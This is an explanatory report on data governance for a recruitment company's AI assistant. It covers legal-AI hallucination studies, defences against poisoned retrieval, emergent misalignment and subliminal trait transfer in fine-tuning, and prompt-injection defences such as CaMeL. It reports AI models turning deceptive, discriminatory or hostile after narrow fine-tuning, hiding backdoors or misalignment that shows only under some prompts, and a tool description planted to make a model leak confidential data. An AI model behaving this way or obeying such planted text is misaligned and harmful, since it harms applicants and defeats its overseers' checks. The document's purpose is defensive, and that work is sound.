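| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, and this narrow corpus mainly made it answer less often. The answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise, so trick questions do not explain the errors.

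The documents themselves were often sound. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI described a ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. A search for similar text will find both cases, but telling which one prevails takes legal knowledge. In the recruitment company's corpus, a group-wide policy and a local exception could cause the same confusion, so each passage should state which rule takes precedence.

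Critics faulted the first version of the study for comparing LexisNexis's general research tool with a narrower Thomson Reuters product, as LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported. The team then added Westlaw's general tool, which hallucinated more often than the other two. A stronger objection today is that the tests date from spring 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the results outdated and argues that current tools do far better.

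Newer evidence supports this only in part. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), specialist collections improved the citations but not the accuracy of the answers. Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal research products and to ChatGPT, which searches the open web. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products were accurate 78 to 81 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 80 per cent, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on the quality of their sources.

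Vals AI did not retest the tools in the Stanford study. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, all the market leaders were missing from the report, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication. Errors still occur in practice. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. One case is not enough to estimate how common such errors are.

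### Citation, support and cause

An answer can cite a source that has little to do with it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and the tool cited a real case by a different judge. The link worked, so a check for invented sources would have passed the answer. Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded if its sources support its main claims, misgrounded if it cites sources that do not, and ungrounded if it cites none. A misgrounded answer is the most dangerous for a busy recruiter because the citation discourages further checking.

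Software can enforce part of this. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that requires the model to produce a supporting sentence before answering. The recruitment company could add a program that checks whether the quoted sentence occurs in the cited passage. It could not determine whether the sentence supports the conclusion, and models often get that step wrong. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from supplied texts, found that 30.8 per cent of Gemini-3-Flash's reasoning steps were unfaithful to the text or to what follows from it.

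Even a passage that supports the answer may not have produced it. If the assistant says that applicants must prove their right to work and cites the company's policy, the model might have given the same answer from its training. With d as the cited passage and the other symbols as before, the passage's effect on the probability of answer y is

effect(d) = p(y | s, u, r, t; θ) − p(y | s, u, r without d, t; θ)

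This resembles the formula for the effect of training documents, but it doesn't require retraining the model. The company can remove the passage, ask the question again several times and compare the answers. But if a second passage contains the same rule, removing only one won't change the answers, even though the model relied on the corpus.

A better test is to alter the rule in a copy of the corpus, for example by changing a notice period from 14 to 17 days wherever it appears, and see whether the answer changes too. The alteration should be modest, because models tend to reject absurd values. If the assistant still gives 14 days while citing the altered policy, its citations don't show where its answers come from. This matters most for rules that differ from common practice, since an answer from training will be right anyway when the company follows common practice.

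### Guarantees against altered passages

Admission checks can miss a planted or altered document, so researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes *RobustRAG*, a defence that has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. A bad passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

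Suppose a recruiter asks whether an applicant with a foreign degree needs a certified translation. The search returns ten passages and the model reads each one separately. Seven readings give "yes", two give "no" and one abstains. If an attacker replaces two of the passages behind the "yes" votes, the worst possible result is 5 to 4, which is still "yes". Replacing three could make it 4 to 5. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up b, changing k passages cannot change the result as long as

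a − k > b + k

For 7 votes to 2, this holds for k up to 2.

This defence works whatever the altered passages contain, including instructions to the model, unlike the defences that depend on recognising hostile text. It assumes that the attacker controls no more than two of the ten passages and that the model gives the same answer each time it reads the same passage. Free-text answers are harder to count than "yes" and "no", because several wordings can mean the same thing. The method suits questions that one passage can answer. If a rule is in one passage and its exception in another, the model will miss the connection because it reads them separately.

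Later work tries to keep some of the connection between passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three passages from the eight that the search returns and combines the results. In its standard test, attackers controlled 20 per cent of the passages, rounded down to one of the eight. That passage would appear in 21 of the 56 possible sets of three, or 37.5 per cent, whereas if the model read each passage separately, it would affect only one of eight readings. Larger sets let the model combine more information but also give each bad passage more influence.

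None of these guarantees covers an error that comes from the model. Suppose ten passages from the company's policies require "five years' experience in total", and training has led the model to read this as five years without a break. All ten readings exclude an applicant who took two years off. The vote is 10 to 0, and no change to any four passages could overturn it, so the guarantee holds even though the answer is wrong. Voting reduces errors that differ between readings, but here the same weights produce the same error in every reading. Adding more approved policies with the same phrase would only increase the majority.

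### Deleting a document

Suppose the company used to ask applicants for a photograph and has abolished the rule. It has to delete the old policy's passages and embeddings, and also stored answers. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that some applications reuse stored answers for similar questions. To delete personal data, the company also needs a record of which passages mention each person, and most deployments don't keep one.

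Deleting the old rule from the corpus changes the retrieved text r but not the weights θ. If the rule was on the company's public careers page, the provider may have collected that page for training. The model may also have learned the same practice from other employers' pages. The company cannot remove what the model learned from any of these pages, including any passages it memorised.

Deleting the policy can make the old rule more likely to return, because nothing in the context then contradicts what the model learned in training. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a law or judgment, then answered from its own knowledge. The company should therefore replace the abolished rule with a short, dated notice that applicants need not send a photograph. Current models usually follow a clear passage, so the notice is likely to work better than deleting the policy.

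This remedy does not suit an applicant's request for erasure, since a notice about the applicant would itself be personal data. The company can delete its own copies and then ask the model about the applicant with retrieval switched off. Any details the model returns came from the weights, and the company can filter them from the output or raise the matter with the provider. The weights may still contain the information even if the model returns nothing.

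## What does fine-tuning on a checked dataset change, and what does it leave in place?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which editing the retrieval corpus or the system prompt does not. The recruitment company's 2,000 ratings come to about 750,000 words, so one person could read them all in around 50 hours and remove any that look unfair. The company would then know what the examples contain, but not everything the model would learn from them.

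### From examples to weights

Each example pairs an input, here a CV and a vacancy, with the rating a recruiter gave. As in pretraining, software adjusts the weights to make the recorded text more probable, but here only the rating counts. Over the whole set, it tries to minimise

L(θ) = −∑ᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its rating, and θ the weights, which start at the provider's values.

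The formula has no term for how the assistant should report an empty database file or advise on pay, but the same weights also produce those answers. Many changes to the weights would fit the ratings about equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The starting weights partly determine which change training produces, and they come from training on data the company has never seen.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A common and cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for one matrix of weights W₀:

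W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α scales its size. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 8 trains only 65,536 for it, or 0.4 per cent as many. The company can switch the adapter off and get the original model back. While the adapter is on, it can affect any calculation that uses the matrix, whatever the subject, so even a small adapter can have broad effects.

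The volume of the ratings is as poor a guide to their influence as it was for the planted documents in pretraining. The ratings would make up only one part in 15 million of a corpus the size of the first Apertus model's.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and gave no warning of it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment". According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

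Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone did not explain the effect. The team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

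Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and career development. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch when checking examples by eye.

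The team then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. One pattern, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had grown stronger. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning strengthens one that makes the bad examples more probable, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that matched such patterns in open-weight models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, though these are only possible causes.

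Giordani argues for another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the provider's safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that models learn general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour confined to one task. This is compatible with the character-based account, since a model that acts badly only in Python has to learn an exception.

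### Rates by model

Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave such answers 40 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues, who argue in *Position* (2026) that this research needs stronger evidence, compare two much lower rates. The rate was 4.01 per cent after training on insecure code in one study, and 5.88 per cent after their own training on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences. When rates are this low, they are not enough to show whether the training data was malicious or merely unusual.

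Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the comparison more uniform. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If r₀ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards, their measure is

shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

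A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Discrimination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
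| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Size made no clear difference. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because its unusual design left the adapter with less to act on. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The team trained each combination only once.

The result for insecure code matters most to the recruitment company. Across the eight models, that dataset produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A shift of that size would take a model from discriminating in 10 per cent of its answers to about 26 per cent. A company that used only the standard questions would approve such a model for hiring.

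But all 13 datasets were chosen for their bad effects. When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. Honest, carefully checked ratings are more like those controls than like insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle and highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The company's main concern should therefore be a minority of bad ratings that its check has missed.

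### What reduces the effect

The share of bad answers that makes a dataset harmful depends on how the model is tested. Wang and colleagues varied this share in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 per cent for insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked the usual questions in a form that resembled the training data. For example, they asked models trained on insecure code to give their answers as a piece of Python text.

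| Training | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the original finding that a legitimate purpose makes insecure code harmless, although GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3 per cent in the same test. Good examples reduced misalignment but made the remaining misalignment harder to find.

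Misaligned behaviour learned in fine-tuning can depend on a prompt's subject as well as its layout. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, if one manager in the warehouse division marked down every candidate with a career break and all other managers rated fairly, the assistant might treat career breaks fairly in general tests but unfairly for warehouse vacancies. The company should test each division's vacancies separately.

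A company that runs the training itself can also change the procedure. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences. A penalty on departing from the original model's answers prevented most misalignment but hindered learning on a harmless task that required very different answers. Mixing in randomly chosen good conversations didn't hinder learning, but it gave weaker protection and made answers less coherent. The best results came from mixing in examples that were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one. On a closed fine-tuning service, the customer chooses the examples but may be unable to add a penalty, so mixing is the more practical defence.

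### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If the company decides that 2,000 ratings are too few and has a model write 8,000 more, a reader could catch a wrong score or an offensive remark among them. But Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that generated data can also carry traits that a reader can't see. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* notes that the work later appeared in *Nature*.

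In one experiment, a "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it to love an animal, such as owls, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model then trains on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's, an effect called subliminal learning.

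How much of a teacher model's hidden preference a student picks up depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat 3 per cent of the time. With an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, the figure was 87 per cent. Nief and colleagues had earlier concluded that the effect was an artefact of adapters, because it peaked at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues trace the peak to using one learning rate for every rank, and with 500,000 sequences they obtained strong transfer from full fine-tuning too. A company that chose a small adapter out of caution could therefore end up with a model that has more of the hidden preference.

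Nief and colleagues found that a trait learned in fine-tuning can appear much less often when the test uses a different system prompt from the training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. When the test used the same system prompt, 97.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt and 13.0 per cent with an empty prompt, the latter not far above the 8.9 per cent for the model without this fine-tuning.

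A teacher model's traits transfer most strongly to a student through number data when the two share a base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, although Cloud and colleagues had considered a shared base necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the pattern by proposing that the teacher's system prompt pushes its internal activity in a certain direction, and that training on the teacher's output reproduces this push in the student. The same push would be less likely to have the same meaning in a model with different internals.

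Ordinary prose can carry a preference between unrelated models more easily. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers passed biases between model families, and no defence they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. Later work found subtle traces that human readers and models could often identify. But the same bias seems to appear in different words depending on which model wrote the data, so a word list that catches one model's traces may miss another's. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that faithful paraphrases can also pass on a trait, even when the text argues against it, and that keyword analysis could not detect the transfer.

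Most of these experiments concern favourite animals and similar preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks that involve tools, though success depended on the exact set-up. None of these studies tested hiring data. Still, if a model prompted to prefer graduates of one university wrote the 8,000 extra ratings, deleting the university's name from them might not remove the preference.

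Reading synthetic data is therefore useful for finding errors, but it can't show that the data is free of hidden traits. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining how the data would change a model's weights, because in their experiments these changes correlated with the trait given to the teacher model. This test requires access to the weights, but any deployer can record which model wrote each example and choose a model from a different family than the one being fine-tuned.

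### Behaviours linked by earlier training

With subliminal learning, the hidden influence is in the deployer's own dataset. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the dataset is harmless and the problem comes from earlier training. The researchers invented three characters with two behaviours each and wrote 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries and news articles. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. The researchers mixed the documents with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture, using the same method as pretraining.

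After this stage, neither behaviour appeared in tests. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers showing only one of the behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style. The other behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents but had the same fine-tuning.

A system prompt could have a similar effect without fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B displayed the second behaviour when a prompt asked only for the first.

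| Behaviour requested | Behaviour that also appeared | With the earlier training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | 56% | 0% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aim of conquering humanity | 47% | 0% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 45% | 0% |

The links were fairly specific. Fine-tuning Qwen on a related behaviour that the documents did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry, brought out the second behaviour in at most 10 per cent of answers. Links could also form a chain. When further documents described a character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. An auditor who read the full corpus one document at a time could therefore miss the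 link.

The experiment shows that such links can form, but not how common they are in commercial models. Its documents stated each link plainly and repeatedly, and Hahm and colleagues do not establish whether realistic pretraining data has the same effect. Real text contains weaker associations of this kind. If the recruitment company wanted its assistant to write like a blunt, old-fashioned hiring manager, the assistant might also adopt that character's opinions on career breaks. Before fine-tuning, the company can look for such links with little effort by asking the unmodified model to adopt the planned style and seeing whether its rankings change.

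### What fine-tuning does well

Fine-tuning is good at teaching what the examples show. In the tests with unrelated behaviours, such as the interest in chemistry, 1,000 examples were enough for Qwen to show the trained behaviour in every answer. The small model trained to abstain on questions about Minecraft also learned to do so, but it applied the behaviour too broadly. Fine-tuning on the recruiters' ratings would probably make the assistant's scores more like the recruiters' own. If the recruiters favoured applicants from certain schools, the assistant would probably learn to favour them too.

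### Erased or suppressed

Like the provider's post-training, fine-tuning may erase a behaviour or only suppress it. If any prompt brings the behaviour back, it was only suppressed, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't prove that it was erased. Examples of suppression include the 0.41 per cent of misaligned answers that remained after 10,000 good conversations, and the memorised text that returned when researchers fine-tuned models on other books.

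Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models tend to revert towards their pretraining. They trained models in successive stages and saved a copy after each. Training a later copy on an earlier stage's data produced a lower training loss than training an earlier copy on a later stage's data, for every model and dataset they tried. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they attribute this to pretraining data being far larger than the data used to align a model. The experiment supports the claim that going back is easier, but the explanation by volume is less convincing, given how much a few thousand examples can change a model.

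Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*, however, differences in the length of the training answers largely explained such rapid recovery. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

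Unlearning gave a clearer result in the study of linked behaviours. Hahm and colleagues trained the model not to show the second behaviour before fine-tuning it on the first, and the second never appeared. But they knew which behaviour to remove, and it might still appear under other prompts or after further training.

If the company's model already favoured unbroken careers, fine-tuning on fair ratings could reduce this preference for CVs like those in the dataset. The preference might return for CVs in another language or after the next round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour the company wants to keep, such as refusing harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even harmless training data made models less likely to refuse.

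### Checks before and after training

The company should record who gave each rating, when, and for which vacancy. Then, if the assistant starts to mark down applicants for career breaks, the company can retrain it without one manager's ratings and compare the results. The company can't run this test on the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a million tokens costs little, so the company can train both versions several times to allow for chance.

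If a model wrote, translated or paraphrased any part of an example, the record should also include the model's name, version and system prompt. If an example's origin is unknown, the company should leave it out. Providers don't always reveal which of their models share a base, so synthetic data from another provider's model is a safer choice than data from a different model by the same provider.

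Before training, the company should put a set of questions to the original model, and afterwards put the same questions to the fine-tuned one. Most should have nothing to do with rating applicants. They could cover pay advice, the handling of an empty database file, and pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Each question should be asked with the real system prompt, with no system prompt, and in the layout of the training examples, because the hidden effects in these experiments often appeared in only one setting. The test also has to be large, because if 0.41 per cent of answers are bad, a test with 200 answers will miss them all about 44 per cent of the time.

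The company can help identify what caused a change by fine-tuning a second model on the same CVs, with neutral summaries in place of ratings. A change that appears in both models probably comes from the extra training itself, while a change that appears only in the first model points to the ratings. If the company used an adapter, it can switch the adapter off while it looks for the cause.

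## Which limits on tools and actions hold whatever the model does?

The system prompt, the retrieval corpus and the fine-tuning set can only influence what the recruitment assistant does. Software outside the model can enforce a limit, because the model only produces text. To send an invitation, the model writes a request that names a tool and gives the details, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. Darapaneni and colleagues call a check at this point "action control", as distinct from access control, which governs who may read the data. If the program refuses the request, the invitation is not sent, whether the request resulted from the provider's training data, an unfair rating or a sentence in a CV.

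### Data that nobody has checked

The company reviews a hiring policy before adding it to the corpus, but nobody reviews a CV, a web page or a database result before the model reads it, and an outsider often wrote it. The model receives this text in the same token sequence as its instructions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) compares the problem with SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code. Programmers can avoid that flaw by sending commands and values to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for values, and training it to give tool outputs low priority makes mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them.

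Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in a document or tool output as an instruction. It is partly a data governance problem, because unchecked data has reached a place where it can act as a command. Filters and detectors for injected instructions have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

Stored memory can carry unchecked data into later sessions. If the assistant reads a CV on Monday and saves a note about it, the note may look like the company's own information on Tuesday. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) proposes storing each result with a label that records how far the system may trust it. The model that plans a later task sees only a description of the stored item. When a tool needs the content, the software fetches it with its original label, so a summary of a CV is still treated as an applicant's text months later.

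Tools from other companies come with descriptions that the model reads, so these descriptions are unchecked data too. Reviewing a tool before installation may not be enough. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers two versions of a mail tool that have identical code but different descriptions, one of which tells the model to put confidential data in the message. The paper proves that if a review produces the same evidence for a safe version and a leaking one, it cannot justify exempting either from later checks. The software has to check again just before the tool runs, when it knows the actual recipient and content.

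### Fewer tools and narrower answers

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs. The recruitment assistant only needs to look up applicants and send invitations, so the company shouldn't give it tools to browse the web, change records or write free-form emails.

It also matters when the software takes a tool away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If the software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could trigger as soon as the agent first reads such text, the text cannot reveal anything to an attacker that the planned task would not have revealed anyway. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call. Withdrawing the tools later leaves a gap, even if the agent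 has not yet opened a confidential file, because the agent may hold private data from an earlier session. Dongol also notes that a program that refused every request would count as secure, so a company has to measure completed tasks separately.

The recruitment assistant must send invitations after reading CVs, so the company cannot remove the sending tool, but it can split the assistant into two models. One chooses which tools to use. The other reads the CVs, has no tools, and must return its findings in a fixed format, such as a whole number of years of experience, "yes" or "no" for a required certificate, and languages from a list. Software discards anything else. A yes-or-no field can contain a wrong answer but not a command or somebody's address. A free-text summary could contain a command or an address, so the software should show it only to the recruiter and never to the model that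 chooses the tools.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines this separation with a record of where each value came from. In Willison's example, a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
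2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email. It records that the content came from outside, and the planning model never sees it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and must return an email address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the mail tool, which is that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one that the user's rules accept, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

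The email cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It can still make the second model return the wrong address. Willison's 2023 two-model design had this weakness, and CaMeL uses the check in step 4 to counter it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rule for values with more than one source. If z is computed from x and y, its label combines theirs:

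ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. For trust, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a CV, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the salary bands, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

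### What the security costs

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills and managing email. CaMeL reduces successful attacks in this test to nearly zero, but some legitimate tasks fail. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks without attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, using both CaMeL and their own extension of it. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. The security rules stopped 17 tasks under both systems, and another 22 failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model would help mainly with those 22.

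AgentDojo also suits systems that plan everything in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, though no attack on it succeeded either. The test is harsh because it contains no predictable tasks and its prompt tells agents not to ask the user for confirmation. The recruitment company's main task is more predictable. A planner can write "read each of the forty CVs, score it, sort the scores" before any model opens a CV, though it could not plan the steps for "follow up anything unusual in the applications" in advance.

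These limits can also interrupt users more often. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents that ask a person whenever the rules do not permit an action. With o3-mini, an agent that requested approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. Their agent, Prudentia, which tracks the origins of data and takes the rules into account when it plans, completed 59.1 per cent without asking. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document once instead of approving each action based on it. A recruiter might reasonably vouch for a manager's list of interview dates, but not for a CV.

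### Newer designs and products

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about order, such as "a recruiter must decide before the system records a rejection". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. In a test on computer-security work, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the test shows what the extension adds but gives little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

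Protecting memory has so far greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Girrens and Wang's label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. In a version where tasks continue over several requests, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that used outside information in an important action, as a recruitment assistant does when it invites someone based on a CV.

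*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click through ordinary programs on a screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance. Planted text could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading screen could still affect which of the prepared steps the agent took. Rules about where data came from are hard to apply to these agents, because the same click can do different things on different screens. The recruitment company is better off with narrow tools such as "invite applicant" than with an agent that operates its mail program.

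PACE has the smallest reported loss of completed tasks, at most three percentage points across eight benchmarks. It checks each call against what the user's request authorises, and it had the lowest attack rate, alone or tied, in 76 of 79 comparisons. However, Li, Wang and colleagues' proofs apply to a strict configuration, and all their experiments used a looser one that can restore a blocked call. A search for attacks adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, but a defence that fails 9 per cent of the time would also pass 30 independent trials about once in 17 attempts. These results are encouraging, but a deployer should not cite them as a guarantee.

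Companies can now buy some of these mechanisms. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company's Agent Framework labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other products, including its GitHub coding assistant. In August 2026, Google published a reference design for agents that change live data (Saboo and Dong, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*). The design requires a cryptographic signature for every database change, runs generated code in isolation, and checks actions against fixed rules outside the model, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. A signature identifies the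 agent that made a change but doesn't show whether the change was right, so the recruitment company would still have to write the rules for its own tools.

### The assistant's worst day

The company could require a recruiter to approve every invitation. Suppose it instead lets the assistant send them without approval, with three limits: invitations go only to addresses on record, the assistant can send at most 30 a day, and only a person can reject an applicant.

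The sending tool accepts only an applicant number and a vacancy number. The program behind it looks up the address in the applicant database, inserts the names and date into a fixed letter, checks how many invitations have gone out, and either sends the letter or blocks it. The assistant's account can read the database but not change it, so the model cannot replace an address. The assistant has no tool for rejections, and the database accepts a rejection only from a recruiter's own login.

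Whatever a CV makes the model do, it can send at most 30 wrong invitations a day and cannot automatically reject anyone. These limits also hold if the pretraining data contains a backdoor or the company's own ratings introduce a bias, even if the company doesn't know about either. The limit on harm depends on the letter's text being fixed. If the model could write the text, an invitation might contain another applicant's details, and the number of letters would no longer measure the harm.

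The daily limit of 30 invitations should apply to any 24-hour period, because a counter that resets at midnight would allow 60 within a few minutes. The limit also only slows the damage, since 30 a day is enough to invite each of the company's 5,000 applicants twice in a year. Someone therefore has to look at the log, and a second limit, on invitations per vacancy, would help.

Each limit applies only to the tools it was written for. If the company later added web search, a query could send an applicant's data to an outside website without changing the invitation count. Dongol's proofs exclude tools like this, whose replies depend on the query. The company would need a rule for what a search may contain, or a separate assistant that can search but cannot read applicant records.

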